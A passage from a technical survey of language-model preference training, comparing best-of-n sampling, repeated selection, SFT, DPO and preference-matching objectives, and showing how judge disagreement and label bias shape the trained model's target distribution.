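Best-of-n involves no explicit penalty, yet its distribution closely resembles the target of reward maximisation with one. Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024), in *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, show that it is essentially the RLHF target for a transformed reward that keeps the same ranking of answers. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, write out the transformation. If no answer is likely to appear twice among the n draws, the distribution is approximately

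π_n(y) ≈ n π_ref(y) F(y)ⁿ⁻¹.

This distribution is the exponential tilt with log F(y) as the reward and β = 1/(n−1), so increasing the number of candidates n has the same effect as weakening the penalty. When repeated candidates are likely, the reward includes a correction term.

The transformed reward depends only on each response's rank, so multiplying every original reward by ten would sharpen the RLHF target but leave best-of-n unchanged. In the example, best-of-4 has a KL divergence of 0.56 from the reference model, the same as the RLHF target at β = 0.5. The two give similar probabilities (0.06, 0.35 and 0.59 for best-of-4, and 0.10, 0.24 and 0.65 for RLHF), and both have a win rate of 0.63.

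Gui and colleagues show that, for long answers, best-of-n has essentially the highest win rate possible at its KL divergence from the reference model. If the ranking is error-free and answers almost never repeat, the win rate is n/(n+1) and the KL divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 4, these are 0.800 and 0.64. The highest possible win rate at that divergence is 0.804, which the IPO target reaches with a β of about 0.20.

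Best-of-4 makes poor answers rarer than the IPO target does, though. An answer that beats a tenth of the alternatives keeps 0.4% of its reference probability under best-of-4 and about 6% under the IPO target. Sessa and colleagues explain that the logarithm in the transformed reward penalises bad answers more than it favours excellent ones.

Beirami and colleagues prove that both expressions are only upper bounds when answers can repeat, although other researchers had often reported the KL expression as exact. In an example with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, while the expression grows without limit as n increases. The approximation is good when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is small, which usually holds for long answers but can fail for short factual ones.

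Best-of-n can also approximate an exponential tilt of the original reward. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) cites a proof that the two become equivalent asymptotically. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives an approximate β for finite n under strong assumptions. This β is proportional to the spread of the rewards and shrinks roughly as 1/√(log n), so increasing n from 10 to 1,000 only about halves it.

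Running best-of-n for every user multiplies the amount of sampling by n. Training on the selected answers moves the extra sampling to the training stage, as Meta did for Llama 2. If the model is flexible enough, the optimum of this training is exactly π_n, the best-of-n distribution.

### Repeated rounds

A single round of training can at most double an answer's probability, but a developer can sample new pairs from the trained model, collect new labels and train again. Each round multiplies an answer's probability by twice its average win probability against the model that produced the pairs. The table shows the example's target after each round, with win rates against the original reference model.

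| Rounds | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 3.0 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 0.69 |

C overtakes A in the second round because the tilts accumulate. Once C dominates, B wins a third of its comparisons and C wins half. The ratio of B to C therefore falls by about a third in each further round, and nothing in the loss stops this decline.

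Ferbach and colleagues prove that if the model can represent any distribution and the reward has a maximum that the original model sometimes reaches, repeated selection converges to the original model restricted to its highest-reward answers. The probabilities of these answers keep their original ratios. Each round raises the average strength of the answers by an amount at least proportional to the variance in strength, so progress slows as the answers become less varied.

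They also relate the number of rounds to β. When the judge chooses from a very large batch each time, t rounds lead to the RLHF target with β = 1/t. After ten rounds, β is 0.1 and C has a probability of 0.9985. With selection from pairs, C reaches only 0.95 after ten rounds. A developer who runs many mild rounds weakens the effective penalty with each one, even though the training code contains no β.

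Error-free best-of-n accumulates much faster. Taking the best of n answers from a model that already reproduces best-of-n is the same as taking the best of n² from the original, so two rounds of best-of-4 equal one of best-of-16. Sessa and colleagues use this fact in a training method that repeatedly fits the model to the best-of-n distribution of a recent copy of itself. In a summarisation experiment with T5, a small language model, the reward kept rising with this method but levelled off when the model was fitted to a fixed best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 distribution. They used a mixture of forward and reverse KL because forward KL alone, which amounts to SFT on the selected answers, achieved lower reward.

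Repetition can also happen without a developer planning it. The image generator Midjourney, for example, offers four images per request and lets the user enlarge a favourite. Researchers have collected the enlarged images into public datasets, and later models may learn from them. Image generators like this motivated Ferbach and colleagues, who found in experiments with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, that repeated selection amplified the biases of the reward. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the same effect on CIFAR-10, where the model produced more airplanes from round to round when airplanes were the preferred class.

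Mixing in fresh samples from the original reference model prevents complete collapse. If they make up half of the data in every round, the process in the example settles at probabilities of 0.39, 0.31 and 0.30 instead of producing only C. Ferbach and colleagues prove that with such mixing the average strength still rises above its starting value, while the KL divergence from the reference stays bounded. The effect depends on the proportion of mixed-in data and on whether people select samples honestly. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, a small amount of real data did not protect the model when some of the people choosing images chose maliciously.

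Judges' tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies repeated selection under these conditions. Without reference data, the model ends up producing a single output, determined by which outputs had an advantage at the start. Selection may therefore lock in an early favourite that judges with fixed tastes would not have ranked first. With enough reference data, the process always reaches the same equilibrium.

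### Winners from other sources

The factor 2w depends on the assumption that the reference model wrote both answers. In many datasets, other models or people wrote them. If the two answers in a pair come independently from distributions μ₁ and μ₂, the distribution of winners is

π*(y) = μ₁(y) P(y beats μ₂) + μ₂(y) P(y beats μ₁),

where P(y beats μ) is the chance that y beats a random answer from μ. The reference model no longer appears, and training can raise an answer's probability by any factor.

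Suppose each pair in the example consists of one answer from the reference model and one from a stronger model that always answers C. The winner is A with probability 0.1, B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.8. C is now four times as likely as under the reference model, and the effective number of answers has fallen to 1.5. If the stronger model's answers won every comparison, the target distribution would put all its probability on C.

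When a model is trained only on preferred samples, the variety of its target distribution depends mainly on who or what wrote those samples. One answer each from a thousand people may be much more varied than the same number of answers from a single polished model, even if raters like both sets equally. The developer's choice of source therefore plays much of the role that β plays in RLHF in controlling variety.

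### When rejected answers add something

To compare SFT with a loss that also uses the losers, it helps to write DPO's optimum in terms of the data. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, assume that winners and losers are independent draws from two distributions, π_w and π_l. The optimum is then

π_DPO(y) ∝ π_ref(y) (π_w(y) / π_l(y))^(1/β).

If β is 1 and the losers come from the reference model, DPO has the same target as SFT on the winners, π_w. At a smaller β, the ratio of winner to loser probabilities is raised to a higher power. With winners distributed as 0.39, 0.33 and 0.28 and losers drawn from the reference model, the DPO target at β = 0.1 would be 0.006, 0.12 and 0.88. DPO can exceed the quality of its winners because the contrast with the losers provides a direction for improvement.

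The independence assumption fails when the winner and loser come from the same judged pair, because a weak answer usually wins only against another weak answer. The error can be small, as in the example with ordinary pairs at β = 1, where the formula gives 0.28, 0.32 and 0.40 instead of the true 0.26, 0.32 and 0.42.

Pan and colleagues also consider training in which the winners stay fixed and the current model supplies the losers. For small β, they show that the DPO gradient is then close to that of SFT plus a weak KL penalty. Putting π in place of π_l in the formula gives the point where such training comes to rest:

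π(y) ∝ π_w(y)^(1/(1+β)) π_ref(y)^(β/(1+β)).

At β = 0.1, this is a geometric average weighted ten to one towards the winners. As the model approaches the distribution of winners, its own samples become more like them, so the loss has little left to contrast.

The model trained to test these ideas was an instruction-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters. The prompts came from two public datasets, 4,603 from Open Assistant 2 and 41,633 from UltraFeedback. A reward model sorted five answers to each prompt into quality levels. The table gives length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares the trained model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model.

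| Training | Winner | Loser | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| DPO | Low | Worst | 15.2 | 25.8 |
| DPO | Medium | Worst | 17.0 | 26.7 |
| DPO | High | Worst | 17.4 | 30.9 |
| DPO | Best | Worst | 20.9 | 36.5 |
| DPO | Best | Low | 19.2 | 34.5 |
| DPO | Best | Medium | 19.3 | 34.2 |
| DPO | Best | High | 19.6 | 33.6 |
| SFT | Best | – | 18.7 | 35.8 |
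| DPO | Best | From current model | 19.0 | 37.6 |

Improving the preferred responses raised the score by 5.7 points on one dataset and 10.7 on the other, while changing the rejected responses moved it by at most 2.9. Better preferred responses also widen the quality gap within each pair, so the researchers ran a further test that held the gap roughly constant. Improving the preferred responses still added 7.1 to 8.7 points, while widening the gap without changing the preferred responses added only 0.8 to 1.4.

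SFT on the best answers did nearly as well as DPO on this test, which supports the claim that the preferred answers contribute most. The rejected answers made more difference on other benchmarks. With UltraFeedback, DPO on the best and worst answers scored 62.2 on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, while SFT scored 57.1. DPO also led by about three points in following precise instructions and in general knowledge. When the rejected answers were low-quality but not the worst, DPO scored 58.6 on TruthfulQA, so much of its advantage there depended on which rejected answers the researchers chose.

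In a second comparison, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains*, trained small models to fill a gap in an existing program. In each pair, the winner was the original developer's code and the loser was a plausible but wrong version from a stronger model, such as one that called a nonexistent method. The researchers used the same 100,000 pairs for DPO and ORPO, and only the winners for SFT. The scores are percentages of completions that exactly match the developer's code. Delulu tests for this kind of invented code, and the other rows test general code completion.

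| Test and model size | Before training | SFT | DPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delulu, 3B | 45.9 | 58.7 | 13.3 | 59.7 |
| Delulu, 7B | 42.9 | 61.7 | 24.2 | 62.4 |
| API calls, 7B | 53.9 | 72.6 | 38.1 | 71.0 |
| Multi-line Python, 7B | 16.1 | 22.9 | 3.4 | 23.7 |
| Multi-line Python, 3B | 27.1 | 11.0 | 19.5 | 9.3 |

SFT matched ORPO, whose loss includes the same next-token term on the preferred answers, while DPO made the models much worse on most tests. Erfanian and colleagues attribute DPO's decline to completions that run past the end of the gap. That can't be the main cause on Delulu, because cutting DPO's output to the correct number of lines raised its score by only 3.6 points for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. Likelihood displacement is a plausible alternative, because it tends to be worst when the two answers are very similar, and the answers in each pair often differed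 by a single name.

The test also suits SFT unusually well, because SFT aims to match the distribution of developers' code and the score counts exact matches with that code. Copying the winners is a weaker goal in open conversation, where many answers are acceptable and the winners may themselves be mediocre. SFT also taught the smaller model to be brief even when the correct completion took several lines (last row of the table), because nearly all the winners in the training data were short.

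Rejected completions can help SFT without entering the loss, because they can be used to choose which preferred completions to train on. Erfanian and colleagues asked three language models to judge each wrong completion, then sorted the training examples into easy, medium and hard groups by how many judges the wrong completion fooled. They trained on the developers' code alone, using 5,000 examples from each group. The score on Delulu was 32.7 for the easy group, 37.4 for the medium one and 37.7 for the hard one.

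Neither study measured how varied the model's outputs were. Erfanian and colleagues always took the model's most likely next token, so each prompt had only one completion, and Pan and colleagues used benchmarks that measure quality. The targets imply that SFT should leave a model more varied than DPO does when the pairs are drawn from the reference model, but these results can't show whether it does.

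## Objectives that reproduce the proportions of preference

Suppose 51% of judges prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to show how a slim majority's preference can completely displace the minority's. An accurate reward model scores the majority's answer higher by ln(51/49), or 0.04, and a model trained only to maximise reward then gives that answer every time. A KL penalty makes the result less extreme, to a degree that depends on β. If the two answers are equally likely under the reference model, the majority's answer gets 60% of the target probability at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.01.

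Xiao and colleagues coined the term "preference collapse" for such extreme outcomes. They propose that a model instead give answers in the proportions in which people prefer them.

### Preference matching

A model is preference matching if

π*(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)),

where the sum runs over all answers. Each answer's probability is its share of the total Bradley–Terry strength, so the odds between any two answers equal the judges' odds. Reward maximisation with only an entropy bonus of weight 1 has this target, which in the three-answer example is 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 whatever the reference model. Its win rate against the reference model is 0.61.

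To find out whether any other objective has the same target, Xiao and colleagues add an unknown term R(π(y)) to the reward and work out what R has to be. At the maximum of Σ π(y) [r(y) + R(π(y))], shifting a little probability between answers gains nothing, so for every answer

r(y) + R(π) + π R′(π) = constant.

Under preference matching, r(y) equals log π(y) plus a constant. Substituting this gives R + πR′ = −log π + constant. The left side is the derivative of πR, and integrating both sides yields

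R(π) = −log π + C₁ + C₂/π.

The constants C₁ and C₂ do not affect training, because the average of C₁ + C₂/π over the model's answers is the same for every model. The remaining term, −log π, averages to the entropy. An entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 is therefore the only term of this kind that produces preference matching.

Unlike this bonus, the KL penalty gives entropy a weight of β instead of 1 and includes the reference model. With β = 1, the target odds of C against A in the example are 1.6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, because the reference model favours A. If the reference model gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, the odds would be 10 to 1. The target odds would match the judges' odds for every pair only if the reference model were uniform. Xiao and colleagues note that other f-divergences have the same bias, and that early stopping reduces it without changing the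 target.

The bias can be large in practice. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers per prompt from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and compared the answers' probabilities under the reference model. In most pairs, one answer had nearly all of the combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They suspect that length is part of the cause, since every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one.

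### Keeping nonsense out

Without the reference model, the matching target can put most of its probability on nonsense, because it gives some probability to every possible string of tokens. Suppose the example also had a million nonsense strings, each with a strength of 0.001. Even A would beat any one of them 99.9% of the time. But their combined strength would be 1,000, against 7 for the three real answers, so the target would be 99.3% nonsense. A million is also a very low figure, since OPT-1.3B's vocabulary of 50,272 tokens allows about 2.5 billion strings of just two tokens.

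When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the plain entropy bonus, its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Perplexity is the inverse of the typical probability of a generated token, and very high values usually mean garbled text. The gap was smaller for Llama-2-7B (7.2 compared with 5.5), but one of its samples repeated the word "thank" over and over.

The same arithmetic also distorts the probabilities of sensible text. If there were ten equally good ways to word B, the matching target would give them 80% of the probability in total and C only 16%, although judges would still prefer C to each of them two times in three. The KL-penalised target avoids this because the reference model already divides B's probability of 0.3 among the wordings. The reference model is a source of bias, but it also stops an answer from gaining probability merely because it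 has many paraphrases.

Xiao and colleagues' conditional variant brings the reference model back in a limited role. It applies the entropy bonus to answers whose reference probability is above a threshold and a KL penalty with β = 1 to all others. The target is proportional to exp(r(y)) above the threshold and to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)) below it. Nonsense stays rare because its reference probability is tiny. Answers above the threshold keep the judges' proportions among themselves. In the example, a threshold of 0.25 would give A, B and C probabilities of 0.26, 0.53 and 0.21. A and B match the judges' odds of 1 to 2, but C, the judges' favourite, falls below the threshold and loses most of its share.

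The experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. An answer of a hundred tokens almost never has a probability that high, so these values make sense only for single tokens. The proof concerns whole answers, so it does not strictly cover a rule applied token by token.

Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each test prompt and calculated each answer's share of their combined probability under the trained model. They then computed the KL divergence of these shares from the split that the reward model predicts. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly. The training data were Anthropic's dialogue comparisons. The table compares ordinary RLHF with the conditional variant at its best threshold.

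| Model | β | Method | Divergence | Average length | Perplexity | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | RLHF | 2.23 | 108 | 4.8 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | Conditional matching | 1.57 | 254 | 5.6 | 0.79 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | RLHF | 1.53 | 131 | 5.5 | 0.92 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.1 | Conditional matching | 1.33 | 256 | 6.2 | 0.90 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | RLHF | 1.17 | 89 | 6.6 | 1.84 |
| OPT-1.3B | 1 | Conditional matching | 0.89 | 241 | 6.8 | 1.57 |
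| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | RLHF | 1.16 | 110 | 6.8 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B | 0.1 | Conditional matching | 0.68 | 229 | 7.1 | 1.71 |

The paper's headline results are a 29% reduction in divergence for Llama-2-7B, from 2.23 to 1.57, and a 41% reduction for OPT-1.3B, from 1.16 to 0.68, each at a different value of β. At the other value in the table, the reductions were 13% for Llama-2-7B and 24% for OPT-1.3B. The researchers divided the reward by β before training, which also changes the split the model has to match, so the divergences are comparable only within one value of β.

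The conditional variant reduced the divergence in every setting, but the models remained far from matching the reward model's preferences. If the reward model rates two answers equally and the trained model assigns all its probability to one of them, the divergence is ln 2, or 0.69. Llama-2-7B's average was about twice that. The answers also became roughly twice as long. At the lowest threshold, Llama-2-7B's average length was 256 at every β, which suggests the answers reached a length limit. Entropy fell in all four comparisons, although the method was developed from an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues think the threshold may concentrate the model on answers that were already likely. These experiments are therefore weak evidence that preference matching makes real output more varied.

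### Separating entropy from cross-entropy

A developer doesn't have to choose between the full KL penalty and a pure entropy bonus. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, start from the fact that KL divergence is a difference of two quantities:

KL(π‖π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π).

H(π) is the model's entropy. H(π, π_ref) = −Σ π(y) log π_ref(y) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives answers that are rare under the reference model. The usual penalty applies the same weight, β, to both. Slocum and colleagues use a weight a for the entropy and b for the cross-entropy and maximise

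J(π) = E[r(y)] + a H(π) − b H(π, π_ref).

Putting everything under one average gives

J(π) = Σ π(y) [r(y) + b log π_ref(y) − a log π(y)]
= −a Σ π(y) log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a)) ).

As in the derivation for RLHF, the expression in the denominator, rescaled to a total of one, is the target:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(b/a) exp(r(y)/a).

Setting a = b = β gives the RLHF target, and setting a = 1 and b = 0 gives preference matching. Setting a = β + η and b = β gives the formula that GX-Chen and colleagues derived for a KL penalty plus an entropy bonus.

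| a | b | A | B | C | Effective number of answers | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 (RLHF) | 0.000002 | 0.0015 | 0.9985 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.7 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 2.4 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0 (matching) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 2.3 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1 (RLHF) | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 2.9 | 0.57 |

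With a = 1 and b = 0.1, the target nearly matches the judges' proportions while depending a little on the reference model. That small dependence may not be enough to exclude nonsense, because a string with a reference probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ has its weight reduced by a factor of only 10¹⁰ when b/a is 0.1.

The ratio a/b works like a sampling temperature applied to whole answers. The new target is the RLHF target for β = b with every probability raised to the power b/a and then rescaled. This preserves how the answers rank by probability, whereas ordinary temperature can change the ranking because it acts on one token at a time. Raising it also makes an unsuitable token more likely at every step of a long answer.

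The corresponding loss for recorded comparisons is a small change to DPO:

L(π) = −E[log σ(a log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)) − b log(π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l)))].

It keeps DPO's weakness with one-sided labels.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on Anthropic's comparisons with b = 0.1 and a between 0.1 and 1.1. They sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of quality against three of diversity, giving nine pairings. Their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with ordinary temperature in all nine, and beat three common ways of filtering out unlikely tokens in six. Quality still declined at the highest settings, but the output never became mostly unintelligible, unlike the output with ordinary temperature.

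In mathematics, the benefit depended on problem difficulty. Slocum and colleagues trained another Mistral-7B model on UltraFeedback, drew 128 solutions to each problem and measured best-of-N accuracy. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On hard grade-school problems, the new loss did 10% better than DPO with 128 samples and matched that DPO result with only 84. Raising *a* also improved calibration, or how well the model's confidence agreed with its accuracy, on multiple-choice questions. DPO made calibration worse than before preference training, while moderate values of *a* improved it and kept accuracy about the same.

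Values of a between those that give RLHF and proportional representation produced the best results. Slocum and colleagues suggest that labelling errors may explain why quality falls as a approaches 1. Raters of the Anthropic data disagreed on 37% of comparisons, and if much of this disagreement is random, favouring the majority removes some of the error.

### Alignment as distribution learning

The argument for preference matching starts from a reward and asks how to turn it into a distribution. Yun, Kim and colleagues, in *Alignment as Distribution Learning*, a paper they later retitled *Beyond RLHF* (2025), go the other way. They assume that an ideal language model π* exists and that judges' choices reveal its probabilities:

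P(y₁ beats y₂) = π*(y₁)^γ / (π*(y₁)^γ + π*(y₂)^γ).

The odds that y₁ wins equal the ratio of the two answers' ideal probabilities, raised to the power γ. Solving for the ideal model gives π*(y) ∝ exp(r(y)/γ), which is preference matching when γ = 1. Yun and colleagues typically set γ between 0 and 1, which makes the target sharper than the judges' split. In the example, the probabilities become 0.05, 0.19 and 0.76 at γ = 0.5, and C's probability rises to 99.9% at γ = 0.1.

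Three losses follow from this assumption:

- Preference maximum likelihood fits the formula directly to the labels. The loss is −E[log σ(γ log(π(y_w)/π(y_l)))], which is the loss of Slocum and colleagues with a = γ and b = 0.
- Preference distillation first fits a reward model, then trains the language model to reproduce the reward model's predicted win probabilities. A prediction of 0.8 replaces a label of 1 or 0.
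- Reverse KL minimisation also fits a reward model, then uses reinforcement learning to maximise the reward plus an entropy bonus of weight γ.

In practice each loss also includes a KL penalty of strength β. For reverse KL minimisation, the target is then the two-parameter family with a = β + γ and b = β.

Yun and colleagues prove that with n comparisons and no KL penalty, the forward KL divergence from the ideal model π* to the trained model is, with high probability, at most a constant divided by n. The proof assumes that the model class contains π*, that rewards are bounded, and that the answers in the comparisons cover those π* would give. The constant grows exponentially with the permitted range of rewards, so the bound can be very loose.

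The constant is smaller for reverse KL minimisation when the reward model is simpler than the language model, because only the reward model has to learn from the recorded answers. Yun and colleagues see this as an explanation for the frequent finding that RLHF beats DPO. However, their explanation compares upper bounds on the error, and the method with the smaller bound does not necessarily have the smaller error.

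They object to how RLHF behaves as data accumulate. A regulariser normally compensates for scarce data and should fade as data become plentiful. In RLHF, the reference model keeps its influence however many labels arrive if β stays fixed, but if β shrinks to zero, the target distribution puts all its probability on the best answer. In a small simulation, the error of RLHF levelled off above zero even with the best β for each amount of data, while the error of reverse KL minimisation kept falling. The simulated judges followed the assumed preference formula, so the result confirms the mathematics but does not test whether real judges follow that formula.

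The objection also depends on treating the KL penalty as a regulariser in the statistical sense. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, the reference model is part of the target distribution. It makes fluent text likely and nonsense unlikely, which developers need however many preference labels they have. Yun and colleagues later softened their position. In their original abstract, they wrote that RLHF "incentivizes degenerate, deterministic solutions", but in the revised one they present their theory as a strong justification for RLHF, subject to a correction.

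The experiments compare each loss with the one most similar to it. The table includes REBEL, an earlier method that fits differences in reward by least squares. For the summaries, GPT-4 compared each model's output with a human-written summary. The last column shows length-corrected scores on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Yun and colleagues did not train this model with the two reinforcement learning methods.

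| Loss | Summaries, Pythia-2.8B | Summaries, Pythia-6.9B | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.3 | 55.6 | 44.7 |
| Preference maximum likelihood | 49.1 | 59.0 | 53.2 |
| REBEL | 71.0 | 82.5 | 52.0 |
| Preference distillation | 73.8 | 83.9 | 54.5 |
| RLHF | 72.0 | 82.0 | – |
| Reverse KL minimisation | 73.0 | 84.0 | – |

The new losses did at least slightly better in every pair, and much better than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. On MT-Bench, another chat test, the differences were negligible. All of these scores measure quality, so they don't show whether the models reproduced the proportions of preference, as the theory predicts they should.

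### What a split among judges means

All of these methods assume a link between how often an answer wins and how often a model should give it, and preference labels can't confirm that link. For any set of Bradley–Terry preferences and any positive exponent γ, some ideal model fits the preferences perfectly, so no number of comparisons can be enough to determine the right γ. The 1/n guarantee applies to whichever ideal model the developer chose.

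Suppose, as in the example, that judges prefer C to B two times in three. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry model as one in which observed choices are a noisy reflection of underlying strengths. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) notes that the formula corresponds to Gumbel-distributed noise, so a judge in effect adds a random error from that distribution to each reward and picks the higher total. If the errors are mistakes, C is better and a third of the labels are wrong. Training the model to match the judges' proportions would then teach it to repeat their mistakes at the same rate.

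Randomness can reflect indifference rather than a mistake, as in Slocum and colleagues' example of a writer who doesn't mind which of two synonyms appears in a sentence. The labels split about evenly, and a model that always used the same word would lose variety for no gain in quality. This justifies variety between answers that are about equally good, but it does not justify giving A one time in seven.

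The split may also measure how much better one answer is than the other. In that case, a moderate margin does not imply that a third of users should get the weaker answer. A developer may still accept lower quality for more variety, and the entropy weight a controls that tradeoff. In the example, matching lowers the win rate from 0.70 to 0.61. But a developer who matches for the sake of variety has no particular reason to set a to 1.

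The case for matching preference proportions is strongest when the split reflects different people with stable, legitimate preferences. Xiao and colleagues imagine a restaurant chain choosing between a vegan dish and a spicy meat dish. A 90–10 split among customers would call for a different decision than a 20–80 split. Even here, a model could also represent these preferences by reporting the split, which would tell a manager who asks only once more than a single sampled recommendation would.

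With three or more answers, pairwise comparisons don't determine the population shares. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that different populations can produce identical pairwise preferences. The table shows how much such populations can differ in the running example. Each row describes a population in which everyone has a fixed ranking, and both populations produce exactly the example's win probabilities.

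| Rankings, best first | A is favourite | B is favourite | C is favourite |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAC 20%, BCA 13%, CAB 33%, CBA 33% | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| ACB 20%, BCA 33%, CAB 13%, CBA 33% | 20% | 33% | 47% |

Preference matching gives A 14% in both populations, although nobody in the first likes A best. No method that uses only pairwise preferences can give every answer exactly the share of people who like it best. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which population shares are compatible with the data and try to guarantee each group a minimum fraction of its share. They favour proportionality for two practical reasons: without regularisation, the output flips completely when support for an answer rises from just under half to just over half of the judges, and a group that misreports its preferences can gain far more influence than its size warrants.

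A rival tradition in voting theory treats the majority's choice as correct. A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each alternative, and Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, consider it natural to require that a model always give such an answer if one exists. C is the Condorcet winner in the example, so preference collapse is the right result by this standard. The paper studies methods that train a model to do at least as well as any opponent in pairwise contests. These methods can mix answers when no Condorcet winner exists. But the paper, three of whose authors also worked on preference matching, proves that no smooth payoff based on pairwise preferences guarantees exact matching, even when the Bradley–Terry model holds. The contests have no entropy bonus, so this result does not rule out the objectives described above.

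Xiao and colleagues, who defend matching, ask for it only on prompts that depend on opinion and have no single correct answer. This answers the objection about mistakes in principle, but a developer can't identify those prompts from the labels alone. Asking the same judges twice would help, since those who reverse themselves are probably guessing or indifferent, while those who repeat their choices but disagree with one another have different preferences.

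Yun and colleagues respond to the objection that their assumption is too strong by noting that the Bradley–Terry part is standard and that every method needs some link between preferences and the desired model. Earlier theorists proved that training converges to the optimum of the RLHF objective but did not explain why anyone should want that optimum. Because the losses Yun and colleagues derive resemble existing ones, they argue that they have only made hidden assumptions explicit. Their criticism of the earlier theory is fair, but a developer who prefers the majority's answer every time can state that assumption just as openly.

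## How errors and biases in the labels enter the target

The target formulas take the judges' preference probabilities as given. Real labels also reflect mistakes, disagreements between judges and tastes that many judges share, and a loss cannot separate these from quality. Skobelev and colleagues note that the distortions from pooling judges who differ and from shared tastes persist however much preference data a developer gathers.

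### What pairwise data determine

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from the recorded comparisons and assume no underlying scores. For each pair of answers, the records determine one number, the fraction of comparisons that the first answer won:

ω(y₁ beats y₂) = P(y₁, y₂) / (P(y₁, y₂) + P(y₂, y₁)),

where P(y₁, y₂) is the share of records with y₁ as the winner and y₂ as the loser. They prove that, apart from a constant and a fixed positive factor, the Bradley–Terry loss is

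E[KL(ω ‖ σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))].

For each pair, the KL divergence compares the recorded preference frequency with the one the scores predict, treating each as a coin's probability of landing heads. Fitting finds the scores that minimize the average divergence across pairs, weighted by how often the data compare each pair. If no set of scores reproduces every recorded frequency, the result depends on which pairs the developer compared most often.

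Suppose that judges in the three-answer example favor A too much when comparing it with C, so C beats A 60% of the time instead of 80%. C still beats B, and B still beats A, two times in three. If the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting rewards rise by 0.37 from A to B and again from B to C, and the RLHF target at β = 0.1 gives C a probability of 0.96. If the same judges compare A with C ten times as often as each of the other pairs, each gap is only 0.23 and C's probability falls to 0.85.

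The fitted score has a simple meaning when winners and losers come independently from two distributions, p₊ and p₋:

r(y) = log(p₊(y) / p₋(y)).

Pukdee and colleagues show that data of this kind always fit the Bradley–Terry model, and that any preferences that fit the model could have arisen this way. Developers create such data when they take every winner from a strong model and every loser from a weak one. The reward then measures how typical an answer is of the strong model, including its mannerisms. If the strong model opens 10% of its answers with a certain phrase and the weak model 1%, the phrase alone adds ln 11, or about 2.4, to the reward, even though no judge evaluated it.

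### Pooling judges with different criteria

Most datasets combine labels from many people and don't record who gave which label. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the judge's identity or the instructions the judge followed. They prove that if all pairs are equally common, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers by their average chance of being preferred to the other answers. This average is called the Borda count, after a voting rule that ranks candidates in the same way.

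The Borda count can contradict a direct majority. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers X, Y, Z and the other 40% rank them Y, Z, X. A majority prefers X to Y, but Y beats Z every time and X beats Z only 60% of the time, so Y's Borda count is 0.7 and X's is 0.6. The fitted reward of Y exceeds that of X by 0.31, and at β = 0.1 the RLHF target multiplies the odds of Y against X by about 21. If the developer never collects comparisons with Z, which no judge ranks first, the order of the rewards reverses. X's reward then exceeds Y's by 0.41, and the target multiplies the odds of X against Y by 58.

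It also gives judges a reason to lie, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the 60% who like X best pretend to like Y least, Y's Borda count drops to 0.4 and X comes first.

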